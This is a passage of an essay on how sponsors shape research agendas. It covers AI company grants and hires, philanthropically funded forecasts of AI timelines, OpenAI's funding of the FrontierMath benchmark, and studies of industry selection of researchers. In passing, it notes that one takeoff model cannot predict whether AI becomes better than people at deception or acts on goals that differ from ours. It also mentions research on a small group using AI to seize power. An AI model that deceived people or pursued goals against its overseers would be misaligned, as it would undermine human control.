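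The researchers control the design and analysis, but they have to share interim findings and coordinate publication with OpenAI to ensure, among other things, "appropriate context". OpenAI could use this to correct misleading sentences or to soften unwelcome ones, so it could influence how results are reported as well as which questions are studied. Keynes notes that it is still unclear how burdensome the companies' approval procedures will be. One researcher told her that the grants are too small to tempt leading academics into changing or hiding results, which seems right for a project worth about $115,000 over a year. For a junior researcher, losing access to the data might matter more than losing the money.

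Anthropic's programme is much larger. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, reported for the Associated Press in June that the company would set up an Economic Futures Research Fund. The company explained its priorities a month later in Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). All five concern ways of responding to disruption:

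- how workplaces adopt AI
- retraining and education
- income support for people who lose their jobs
- giving workers a stake in AI's profits
- public investment, including guaranteed jobs

An earlier Anthropic programme, launched in 2025, focused more on AI's actual effects. Its questions included how quickly new jobs were appearing compared with the ones AI displaced, and it offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000. The new fund will mostly make grants of $5 million to $30 million, and none below $1 million. At the usual size, $200 million would pay for about seven to 40 projects. Anthropic says it found many small grants hard to manage, and a serious trial of income support does cost millions. But an economist working alone on an inexpensive, awkward question will need another funder.

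The shift towards remedies resembles the sugar industry's interest in ways to prevent tooth decay that didn't require people to eat less sugar. Retraining and income support would help people cope with AI without reducing its sales, and none of the directions Anthropic lists is about whether companies should release such systems more slowly. However, the list includes taxes on computing power and automation, which could cost Anthropic money, and the company welcomes ideas that aren't on it. If displacement becomes widespread, governments will badly need evidence on what works, and few other funders could pay for research on this scale. The money seems to add to existing research funding, so its main danger is that it will draw the best teams for large trials away from other questions.

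Free products can steer research as well. OpenAI has offered 100,000 academics free access to ChatGPT, which makes it cheaper to use AI in research but not much easier to study AI itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), the offer is aimed at mathematics and the sciences, not at people who study AI. Many of those people want a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and its training data. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to the weights helps prevent misuse.

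### Hiring, and the hope of being hired

Since May 2026, Google has hired the economist Alex Imas from the University of Chicago, and Anthropic has hired Chad Jones from Stanford and Anton Korinek from the University of Virginia. Tiku notes that all three had previously written about the possible economic benefits of very advanced AI. The companies mainly selected economists whose views they didn't need to change. At least one already had a relationship with the company that hired him. In November 2025, Frazier, Chandar and colleagues (2025) introduced Korinek in *Scaling Laws* as a new member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

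A professor who joins a company also stops being an independent expert, at least for a while, and will probably work on questions that the company's data can answer. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's effects on workers, told Tiku she was confident the three would push for the release of more data. She also said the public would lose out if they couldn't speak freely, because few people both understand the technology so well and have the public's trust. All three are on leave from their universities, so they have somewhere to return to and a scholarly reputation to protect.

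Universities will find it hard to compete for AI researchers. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) tracked 42,000 of them over two decades and found that the top 1% of scientists who publish from industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. Some researchers still turn the companies down. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Frazier and Bharat Chandar, one of the economists behind the payroll study, warn that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

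The prospect of a job may also influence people whom no company has hired. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that merely knowing the companies are recruiting can narrow what researchers study and which policies they recommend. Speaking from his former office at MIT, he said most people on his floor had some idea of working at Anthropic one day. He has publicly promised never to work for a big tech company.

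If Casper is right, the universities that Strauss and colleagues examined are a poor guide to what academics would study if the companies weren't hiring. A graduate student who hopes to work at Anthropic has a good reason to write about alignment now, which could help explain why universities publish so little on how people use AI. The companies would then be shaping the research of people they had never paid. But Casper is describing his impression of his colleagues, and some of them may want to work at Anthropic because they already cared about the problems it studies.

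## Which AI futures get modelled

Anthropic's economists can check their method against new unemployment figures every month. Researchers studying what AI will do in ten years need a model, which covers only the scenarios its builders chose. Industry groups commissioned some of the scenarios used in climate economics. Philanthropists who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe paid for several of the best-known models of AI's future. These donors have no product to protect, but they care which futures other people take seriously, so researchers might have modelled different futures without their money.

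### Four forecasts and who paid for them

Two of the older models came from inside a funder, Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation had $20 billion and probably most of the money in AI safety. It asked one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) used comparisons with biology, such as the human brain, to estimate how much computing power "transformative" AI would need and when someone could afford it. By transformative she meant AI that could raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Her median date was 2050. According to a summary by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, she left a 10% chance that all the comparisons greatly underestimated the computing power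 needed.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a report by another of its researchers, Tom Davidson, on how suddenly the change would come. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Without help from AI, he expected the effective compute in the largest training run to roughly triple each year, which implied eight years. A fuller model with more bottlenecks gave 12 years. When he let AI speed up research and economic growth, this fell to five. Running the model many times with different plausible inputs gave a median of about three.

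Davidson's work also shows how much a forecast can depend on what the model includes. He kept Cotra's assumptions about the computing power needed for training, but allowed for larger budgets, for AI speeding up its own development, and for running the finished systems on huge amounts of computing power. With these changes, the median date for AI that can do all cognitive work moved from 2053 to 2043.

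Epoch AI had programmed Davidson's model, and in 2025 it released a broader one. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) connects spending on AI to automation, automation to economic output, and output back to spending on AI. The paper's acknowledgements list no funder, but Epoch AI's *Our funding* shows that Open Philanthropy had given the organisation about $13 million by the time GATE came out. The total has since reached nearly $48 million, about 96% of the donations that Epoch lists with an amount.

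The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when AI will be able to replace the people who build it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, all the project's forecasters predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, much earlier than Cotra's and Davidson's. The project says its money comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one unnamed major individual donor. In September 2025 it reported a $1.44 million grant from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors, according to Manifund's *AI Futures Project*.

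| Forecast | Who paid | Question | Main assumption | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer | When will AI transform the economy? | Biology gives a rough idea of the computing power needed | AI speeding up AI research |
| Takeoff model, 2023 | Open Philanthropy, Davidson's employer | How long from AI that can do 20% of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it? | Enough effective compute will produce it | Delays in putting AI to use; shortages of data |
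| GATE, 2025 | Epoch AI, whose largest donor is Open Philanthropy | How will automation change output and investment? | A single planner invests for everyone's benefit | Competing companies, prices, wages, legal limits on automation |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, one major donor and smaller gifts | When could AI replace the best AI researchers? | No substantial deliberate slowdown | The effects of a slowdown, which the group describes in a separate scenario |

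Many of the same people worked on these models or commented on them. Eduardo Infante Roldán, who led the engineering for GATE, had also worked on Davidson's model. Kokotajlo and the economist Anton Korinek gave feedback on both. Korinek, whom Anthropic hired in 2026, also co-edited the National Bureau of Economic Research's volume *The Economics of Transformative AI* with Agrawal and Brynjolfsson (2026). In a field this small, a funder could affect the research agenda by supporting a few people, but those people might have built similar models with someone else's money.

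### Slow progress and slow adoption

AI could change the economy slowly because it is hard to build, or because hospitals, courts and small businesses are slow to adopt it. The first three models deal mostly with the difficulty of building it.

Cotra's definition of transformative AI assumes that people use it wherever it would be profitable. Davidson counted a task as one that AI could "readily" do if organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. His timeline therefore ends when AI could take over the work, which may be long before it does. He listed this as a limitation and adjusted his own forecast partly to allow for delays. His model gave a one in ten chance that the transition would take more than 12.5 years, while he personally gave a one in ten chance that it would take more than 20.

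Users of GATE can model gradual automation, mainly by raising how much extra computing power AI needs to take over more tasks. They can also make it expensive to build computing capacity quickly, or cap large training runs. But GATE does not include rules that might stop AI from replacing lawyers or judges. Erdil and colleagues left those for a future version.

Other futures are hard to represent in GATE for different reasons:

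- **Concentrated wealth and power.** One household stands in for the whole population, so nobody in the model can get rich at anyone else's expense. Even in the setting where workers who lose their jobs never work again, the model tracks only the household's total consumption.
- **A collapse in AI investment.** Investment can fall if AI turns out to be disappointing, but the model has no share prices or interest rates and so can't have a financial crash.

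Davidson's model also leaves out gradual loss of human control. It can estimate when the economy might grow by 30% a year, but it can't predict whether AI will become better than people at deception, or what AI will do if its goals differ from ours.

Four models are too small a sample to show that researchers have neglected these futures, and other work covers several of the missing subjects. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), for example, predicted that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. Forethought, a research organisation, studies how a small group might use AI to seize power. Epoch's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, also supports this work by recommending Forethought to other donors, according to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser*.

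The AI Futures Project has looked beyond its best-known scenario. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving within about three years, but they called this one of many possible futures and planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. The group has since published an article on superhuman AIs competing for control. In its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to the group's fundraising page. Progress in that scenario is slow because governments choose to wait, and there is little about what happens if businesses are slow to adopt AI.

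The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, set out to cover a range of futures. It built several scenarios from 25 factors that could shape AI's development, following methods used by the UN's climate panel and the oil company Shell.

*AI 2040* and CFG's work are mainly written scenarios. These can alert a government to a possibility, but an official comparing policies often needs an estimate of how much each policy would gain or lose, and can easily leave out a future that has no such estimate.

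### An invented policy with a missing number

Suppose a government is considering an expensive plan to retrain office workers before AI can replace them. If AI advances fast, the plan is worth +10. If AI advances slowly, it is worth −6, because many people will have left good jobs they could have kept. Everyone agrees that the chance of fast progress is 0.3 and of slow progress 0.7.

| What researchers have modelled | Fast case | Slow case | Apparent value of the plan |
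|---|---|---|---|
| Both cases | 0.3 × 10 = +3 | 0.7 × −6 = −4.2 | −1.2 |
| Only the fast case, with 0 entered for the other | 0.3 × 10 = +3 | 0.7 × 0 = 0 | +3 |

If researchers have modelled only the fast case, the plan looks worthwhile even though the government should reject it. The mistake is treating the plan's unknown value in the other cases as zero. This happens even though the model of fast AI is correct and nobody has exaggerated the chance of fast progress.

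An official probably wouldn't do this on purpose. But if a briefing describes the plan's benefits under fast progress and doesn't mention slow progress, readers may make the same mistake without noticing, much as readers of the commissioned climate studies could overlook the benefits of cutting emissions.

A rough guess would have been enough to avoid the error. The plan is worth doing only if the loss in the slow case is less than about 4.3, since 0.7 × 4.3 is about 3. An official who guessed a loss of 5 would have valued the plan at −0.5 and correctly turned it down. So a simple model of a future that researchers haven't modelled may be more useful than another improvement to a model of a well-studied one.

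A cruder mistake is to treat the share of models about an outcome as its probability. Suppose nine out of ten published models are about fast progress, and a reader concludes that fast progress has a 90% chance. The reader would then value the plan at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6, or +8.4, using the right value for each case but distorted probabilities. The reader could correct the probabilities by remembering that the number of models partly depends on what funders wanted to know. That correction wouldn't help the official who has no estimate of the plan's value in the slow case.

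Funders can have good reasons to study a future they think is unlikely. In the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant said that many Open Philanthropy staff had focused on futures in which AI arrived soon and was dangerous, because they thought their money could do more good there. The number of studies about a future is therefore a poor guide to how likely it is, even in the funder's view.

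### A dispute over Open Philanthropy's influence

That discussion began in 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. He wrote that the foundation Open Philanthropy and its allies had badly underestimated how soon advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, the opposite of the error one might expect from a funder worried about AI. He believed that these views had controlled funding and that their supporters had promoted them "at the expense of saner beliefs".

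Defenders of Open Philanthropy replied that outsiders had expected even slower progress. In a 2020 report, Cotra had predicted that a training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. In 2022, superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, predicted that the most expensive run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. The superforecasters' figures appear to come from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk. One defender argued that if the superforecasters had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they would have predicted faster progress.

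A critic answered that the foundation had shown what kind of disagreement it wanted. The foundation had run a contest for essays that might change its views, and the critic said all the prize money went to essays arguing that AI was further off or less dangerous. That could have discouraged people from arguing that AI was closer or more dangerous. But the judges may have found the winning essays more convincing, and it's impossible to tell from the list of winners alone whether anything went wrong.

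Funding is well documented, at least for Epoch, but the evidence that it changed which scenarios researchers modelled is much weaker. Nobody in the dispute produced a case of a funder asking a modeller to drop a scenario, and Cotra warned that her conclusions did not yet reflect her employer's "institutional view". Open Philanthropy did choose the question she worked on, which is a direct form of agenda-setting. It is much harder to tell whether that choice took effort away from modelling other futures, because that would require knowing what she and others would have studied instead.

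### Other reasons for the missing futures

Some futures are hard to model. Erdil and colleagues assumed a single planner because modelling competing companies would have required "potentially arbitrary choices" about how the market works. They treated physical and mental work alike partly because nobody has good measurements of how much physical tasks are worth or how quickly robots could take them over. They also left out AI's effect on research in other fields. Including it would often have made growth accelerate without limit, which the model could not easily have handled.

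GATE may underestimate growth because it ignores AI's contribution to general research, and it may predict automation too early because it ignores shortages of training data. The first omission suggests that the aim was not to make AI look as fast as possible.

The available data also influence which futures get modelled. Researchers have good records of how much computing power AI companies use, partly because Epoch AI has spent years collecting them, as its *What is Epoch* explains. These records make it much easier to build a model around computing power. Funding helped make them available, and in March 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch another $2.74 million to track data centres. A funder that paid for equally good records of how hospitals adopt software would make slow adoption easier to model too.

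The companies' own disclosures also affect forecasts, because forecasters can only extend a trend if they have data on it. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast includes two reasonable methods that extend such trends. One uses Anthropic's graph of how much of its research and development AI has automated, and the other uses reports of how much faster AI makes people work.

Modellers also have their own interests. People who spend years modelling rapid automation probably thought it was important before anyone paid them. Epoch invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio, reasoning that any gains would give it more to spend in futures where its work matters most. Three of GATE's six main contributors went on to write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025),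 they argue against the kind of fears that motivate many safety funders. Open Philanthropy therefore doesn't seem to have carefully selected modellers who shared its worries.

The philanthropists' best defence is that they paid for research on a future most others were ignoring. The retraining example also works in reverse. If the plan were worth +20 under fast progress, its expected value would be 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 6, or +1.8, but a government that modelled only the slow case would put it at −4.2 and reject a good plan. In 2022, when even experienced forecasters expected training budgets to grow very slowly, the fast case may well have been the one that needed more work.

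Later events have strengthened this defence. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect. The group's earlier predictions had overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was only about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%.

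Publishing that result is some evidence against influence, since a group under pressure to make AI progress look fast might have withheld it. But it doesn't show whether the group's agenda was influenced, because a group can grade its predictions honestly while spending nearly all its time on one kind of future. The group also wants companies to pause or slow frontier AI development, and a forecast that dangerous AI is close supports that position. But if its members really expect AI to replace top researchers in 2027, calling for a pause is a natural response, and the forecast may well have come before the position.

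### OpenAI and a mathematics test

A sponsor can also affect forecasts by paying for one kind of measurement. In 2024, Epoch created FrontierMath, a benchmark, or standard test, of unpublished mathematics problems. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2% on it, but OpenAI's o3 scored just over 25% in the company's demonstration. People later learned that OpenAI had paid for the test.

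Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see all the questions and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch was withholding. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it got only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

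Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. But Epoch later said that the agreement had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it should have been more open with them.

The secrecy and OpenAI's access to the solutions raise concerns about influence, because outsiders couldn't easily rule out that the company had used the problems while developing o3. The 50 withheld solutions were meant to allow a fairer test. Separately, OpenAI could have paid for a test on a different subject, such as whether chatbots give safe medical advice, but a good score on difficult mathematics probably does more for a company's reputation than a mediocre score on medical safety.

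But Epoch had already run a pilot of a mathematics test with money from the investor Nat Friedman, and it approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. So this looks partly like selection, since OpenAI found researchers who were already building a test that suited it. OpenAI's money also let them build a much larger test, which increased the share of AI testing devoted to mathematics. Since then, Schmidt Sciences has paid for a pilot using unsolved problems, and Google DeepMind has paid for an evaluation of its own mathematics system.

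What people measure can then affect what forecasters predict. The AI Futures Project's model originally relied on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in this method. Nobody knew how long a task AI would have to complete to replace human programmers, and disagreement about the shape of the trend could lead to vastly different predictions. The group has since added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. A long series of measurements of how quickly schools or courts adopt AI would allow similar forecasts of adoption.

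### The same test for companies, safety funders and critics

Epoch's list of clients shows agenda-setting more clearly than its donations do, because the list includes what each client paid for. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, worked with Epoch on how much power AI training would need. Sequoia Capital Global Equities, an investment fund, paid for research on trends in one method of training AI. xAI and Google DeepMind paid for evaluations of AI models. In each case, the subject was close to the client's business.

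Epoch AI says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes. That protects the findings of commissioned work, but the client still helps choose the question. Epoch also considers whether a project will improve its understanding of AI, and says any profits go mainly towards its public research. If that research covers subjects no client would pay for, commissions could broaden the overall agenda.

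Safety funders are often open about their priorities. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the new fund will focus on technical safety and governance, with grants on subjects such as digital sentience expected to be a small minority. By one count, about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant money went to AI. Readers of these announcements will know what kind of research to expect, but a politician who sees only the resulting forecast may not know the funder's priorities.

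At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, too, much can depend on who evaluates the applications. The fund divides its recommendations into separate tracks. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that the Main track recommended $1.53 million for the AI Futures Project and nothing for the AI & Democracy Foundation, while the Fairness track recommended $195,000 for the foundation and nothing for the project. Both sums came from the same donor, Jaan Tallinn, so a change of evaluators could have changed which group got funded, even if his views had stayed the same.

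Critics of the AI industry have sponsors too. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, takes no money from corporate donors. It says its funding comes from foundations, which generally don't tie the money to particular projects and don't dictate the institute's results. *Our funding*, from the European group CFG, says that CFG got its first money from two philanthropic foundations and does not accept primary funding from companies or governments.

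These policies reduce the risk that a company will influence the findings, but they can't make the choice of subjects neutral. Funders can support more research on a subject without asking for a particular study. A foundation that wants more research on the harms of AI can give an unrestricted grant to an organisation that already studies them, and a donor who fears rapid progress can support people who already forecast it.

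## Does money move research topics, or find researchers already there?

In research on exercise, natural gas and misinformation, company funding was associated with topics convenient for the sponsors. But counting papers by sponsor can't show whether the money drew researchers to those topics or went to researchers already studying them.

### What topic counts can show

In 2018 Alice Fabbri, Lisa Bero and two colleagues published a scoping review of how industry sponsors affect research agendas in any field. They found only 36 studies, which the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) sorts into three groups.

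Nineteen cross-sectional studies compared research topics by sponsor and found that companies favour products and activities they can sell. Because these studies looked at a single point in time, they can show that company-funded nutritionists study single nutrients more often than other nutritionists do, but not whether they already did so before companies funded them.

Seven studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. Such documents can show what a sponsor wanted and how it tried to get it, for example by bringing outside scientists onto its committees. They are much less useful for working out what those scientists would otherwise have studied, as the history of the tooth decay programme showed.

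The other ten studies asked researchers about their experiences. Researchers with industry funding tended to shift towards applied work with commercial uses. This is the closest the review comes to evidence that money moves topics, but it relies on people's own accounts, and their opinions about industry's proper role tended to match whether they accepted its money. There is little research on how scientists come to seek industry funding, according to *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of people who took alcohol industry money early in their careers.

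An older study by Deborah Barnes and Bero gets a little further by comparing two sets of projects with the same sponsor, the tobacco companies' Center for Indoor Air Research. Bero described it at the National Academies workshop. Most of the Center's projects went through peer review, and none of these focused on second-hand smoke. They asked, for example, whether carpet fumes were harmful or whether an office plant improved the air. A smaller set skipped peer review and focused on second-hand smoke, and the companies used those projects in court. So the sponsor apparently wanted some research on smoke, but not from the scientists whose projects went through peer review. This is good evidence about the sponsor's strategy, but it doesn't show whether the carpet researchers would have studied carpets anyway.

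### How a field can go wrong when nobody changes their methods

Holman and Bruner built their model to find out how much selection could do alone. It is a computer simulation of 20 scientists who want to know whether a drug is better than no treatment. In truth, treatment succeeds 45% of the time with the drug and 50% without it. The simulation then runs in rounds:

1. Each scientist tests whichever option they currently think is better, usually on 50 to 100 patients. They update their beliefs using their own results and those of the scientists they are in contact with.
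2. Scientists have different ways of judging success, as the heart researchers did when some counted deaths and others counted irregular heartbeats. The model gives each scientist a personal success rate for each option, scattered around the true rate.
3. A company funds every scientist whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is. The money pays for 20 or 100 extra patients per round.
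4. Now and then a scientist leaves and a newcomer arrives, who copies the methods of someone already in the field. The more patients a scientist tests, the more likely the newcomer is to copy them.

Suppose 20 scientists each test 75 patients per round, and five of them use methods that suit the company. Without its money, those five test a quarter of the patients and train about a quarter of the newcomers. If the company pays for each of the five to test 100 extra patients, they test 875 out of 2,000, or 44%, and train about the same share of newcomers. Over many rounds their methods spread, and the other scientists, who take published results at face value, see more and more evidence for the drug.

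Holman and Bruner found that even small amounts of company funding made the scientific community significantly less likely to settle on the right answer, and larger amounts made it less likely still. When all the scientists used the same method, the money had no effect because the company had no one to favor. But varied methods also led the community to wrong answers without company money, so the sponsor makes an existing weakness worse.

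They then added a public agency that funded the most productive scientists. This made matters worse, because the company's money had already made the scientists it funded more productive. The agency helped if it ignored the trials the company had paid for.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real company knows in advance how each scientist's experiments will turn out. In their version, the company starts without this knowledge, funds some of 100 scientists, and becomes more likely to fund those whose results it liked. It makes half its choices at random so that it keeps finding new scientists. The company could still stop the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and when their methods varied a lot, it could lead most of them to the wrong answer.

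On average, their scientists have a 55% chance of confirming the true hypothesis. If those chances vary with a standard deviation of two percentage points, fewer than one scientist in 100 will get the wrong answer more often than the right one. With a standard deviation of ten points, about 31 in 100 will, and the company only has to find them. Philosophers of science usually regard a diversity of approaches as a protection against bias. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto don't dispute its value, but they point out that a sponsor can exploit it.

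Their company also has more power than most real ones. Only funded scientists produce results in the model, so as the sole funder, the company controls all the new evidence. When they added a second funder that chose scientists at random, it was harder for the company to mislead the field.

Rules about methods may offer some protection too. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that drug approval requirements limit how far companies can bend research by restricting which methods are acceptable. That fits both models, although the rules would offer no protection if the regulator settled on a poor method.

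The simulations establish that selection is enough to mislead a field of honest scientists. They can't tell us how often it has happened.

### The same process with topics

In both models the scientists disagree about a single question. But the process works just as well if they differ in what they study.

Suppose a field has 20 researchers who each publish three papers a year. Ten study exercise and ten study sugary drinks. A soft drink company funds the exercise researchers, who double their output. Each year one randomly chosen researcher retires and a newcomer joins, choosing a subject with probability proportional to the number of papers on it.

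| | Exercise researchers | Drinks researchers | Exercise papers a year | Drinks papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grants | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| First year of grants | 10 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| After 20 years, on average | 13 | 7 | 78 | 21 |

The company has funded only people who were already studying exercise, and none of them has changed subject. Although the company only selected among existing researchers, the field has gone from an even split between papers on exercise and papers on drinks to nearly four on exercise for every one on drinks.

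At first the funding adds to existing research, since drinks researchers publish as much as before. Drinks research declines later, as researchers who retire become harder to replace. A study covering only the first few years would find almost no displaced research.

A slant in topics is also harder to correct than a slant in methods. The antiarrhythmic drugs looked good until a large trial contradicted the earlier studies. But no study of sugary drinks can contradict a sound study of exercise, so readers of the literature get no sign that something has gone wrong. Choosing whom to fund is also easier for the company, because it can look up a scientist's subject on a university web page and doesn't have to learn whose experiments will turn out well.

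The example assumes that the number of jobs is fixed and that newcomers choose the topics with the most papers. If the company's money created new posts, the drinks group might not shrink. And if students cared more about what worried the public than about which laboratories were busiest, some would still choose to study drinks.

### What it costs to move a scientist

A sponsor could also pay the drinks researchers to switch topics. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, has used data on NIH grants to estimate how much it costs to get scientists to do this.

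Besides funding scientists' own proposals, the NIH issues requests for applications, which set aside money for a subject the agency has chosen. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these requests to see which scientists would leave their usual work for the money. He scored how similar each request was to a scientist's earlier publications, using a program that rates two texts as alike when they share many rare terms. He then estimated how the decision to apply depended on that similarity, the money on offer and the likely number of competitors.

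A scientist's similarity to a request mattered far more than money. The effect of being among the closest 1% of scientists was roughly 100 times as large as the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). An early abstract of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), reports that moving a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

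One standard deviation is a small move, between projects that most people would consider nearly the same. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. A project about one standard deviation further away would be a monkey trial of a vaccine against a relative of HIV.

At these prices, a company that wants more research on exercise would do better to fund exercise researchers than to pay diet researchers to switch topics. The estimate therefore makes it more plausible that selection explains the patterns in earlier sections, and less likely that sponsors persuaded many established scientists to change topics.

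The price might be lower in other settings. NIH staff told Myers that they often use these requests to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, so some of the subjects may have been unpopular with scientists. He also measured how far scientists had moved from their earlier publications, which excluded students choosing their first subject. Students have no laboratory to re-equip and little expertise to abandon, so they are probably much cheaper to attract.

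A sponsor may also need researchers to change topic only slightly. Switching from counting deaths to counting irregular heartbeats made dangerous drugs look effective, but a cardiologist who made that switch would use mostly the same vocabulary as before and might hardly register on Myers's scale.

Scientists who would need a lot of money to change topics are not necessarily working on what they would most like to study. In a survey of scientists who had received money from Fast Grants, a programme known for quick decisions, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. They may have fitted their work to those demands years earlier, in which case data from a single point in their careers would make it look as if they had always worked on their current topics.

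Paying scientists to change topics isn't necessarily wasteful. Myers found that the requests may attract more productive scientists, whose higher productivity could more than cover the extra cost.

### When private money replaces public money

Another way to look for a causal effect is to follow researchers whose public funding suddenly falls. *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, does this with grant records from 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. It identifies 61 narrow federal programmes, such as one for research on cardiovascular disease, whose budgets dropped by at least 40% in a year and later recovered. It then compares about 1,300 people who had relied on those programmes with 16,700 who had relied on programmes without such cuts.

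| Outcome | Change after a federal cut |
|---|---|
| Researchers' total funding | Down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that get any | Up 29% |
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of being named on a patent in a given year | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | Down about 80% |

The lost publications were mostly basic research and tended to be more highly cited. The extra patents were less influential than usual and more often belonged to private companies.

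Selection can't easily explain these changes, because Congress's budget decisions, not the scientists' interests, determined who lost money. The scientists also had less money overall, which could explain the drop in papers but hardly the rise in patents. Babina and colleagues think the main cause was the terms of private funding. Companies' contracts with universities usually give the sponsor broad rights over the results, while federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish or start a business.

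This is the best evidence here that the source of money changes what the same people produce, but it is mostly about who owns the results and how basic the research is. Babina and colleagues did not measure whether heart researchers moved from diet to drugs, for example, or avoided questions that might embarrass a sponsor. Their publication data cover only biomedicine, and their "private" category includes non-profits as well as companies.

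A much larger experiment has been under way in the United States since 2025. IPM Newsroom's *What losing billions in federal grants means for universities, and the nation* reports that industry is unlikely to replace all the lost grant money. Ginexi's *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?* describes a fundamental restructuring of the NIH's grant system, including how the agency announces its priorities.

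These changes could reveal a lot about how topics respond to money, but they will be harder to interpret than the earlier cuts, when Babina and colleagues could compare each affected field with unaffected ones. When cuts reach many fields at once and the rules change at the same time, fewer researchers remain unaffected for comparison. The most useful comparison may be between fields that companies are keen to fund and fields that they aren't, such as research on dietary patterns.

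### The case that academic agendas have not been skewed

Some researchers doubt that commercial ties have changed academic agendas much. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* (Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues, 2021) cites three works that reached this conclusion, by D'Este and Perkmann, Foray and Lissoni, and Boardman and Ponomariov. It also cites two that found the opposite.

Myers's estimate gives some support to those who doubt that money moves research topics. If it takes an extra $1 million a year to get a biomedical scientist to change topics slightly, an ordinary industry grant won't lead many researchers to make a large change.

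Testoni and colleagues object to the earlier research on both sides. Much of it relies on surveys and interviews, but scientists may not notice what shapes their choices. It also covers only direct links with companies, so it can miss indirect influence. For example, a university that works closely with a drug company may pass on the company's priorities to a second university that has no dealings with it.

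Surveys that ask scientists whether industry has changed their agenda can also miss a sponsor's influence, because the scientists a sponsor selected will truthfully answer no. All 20 researchers in the invented example could say that they had never changed subject for money, while their field became lopsided. So the doubters may be right about individual scientists even if sponsorship has skewed the literature.

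To get around the limits of surveys, Testoni and colleagues mapped who wrote papers with whom, using 95,415 articles published between 1999 and 2018. The articles came from the 30 biomedical journals with the highest impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. They plotted the 200 most connected institutions. Five large drug companies appeared on the map in each decade, and their direct links to other institutions rose from 15 to 32. Roche went from one link to 11, spread over four clusters of institutions.

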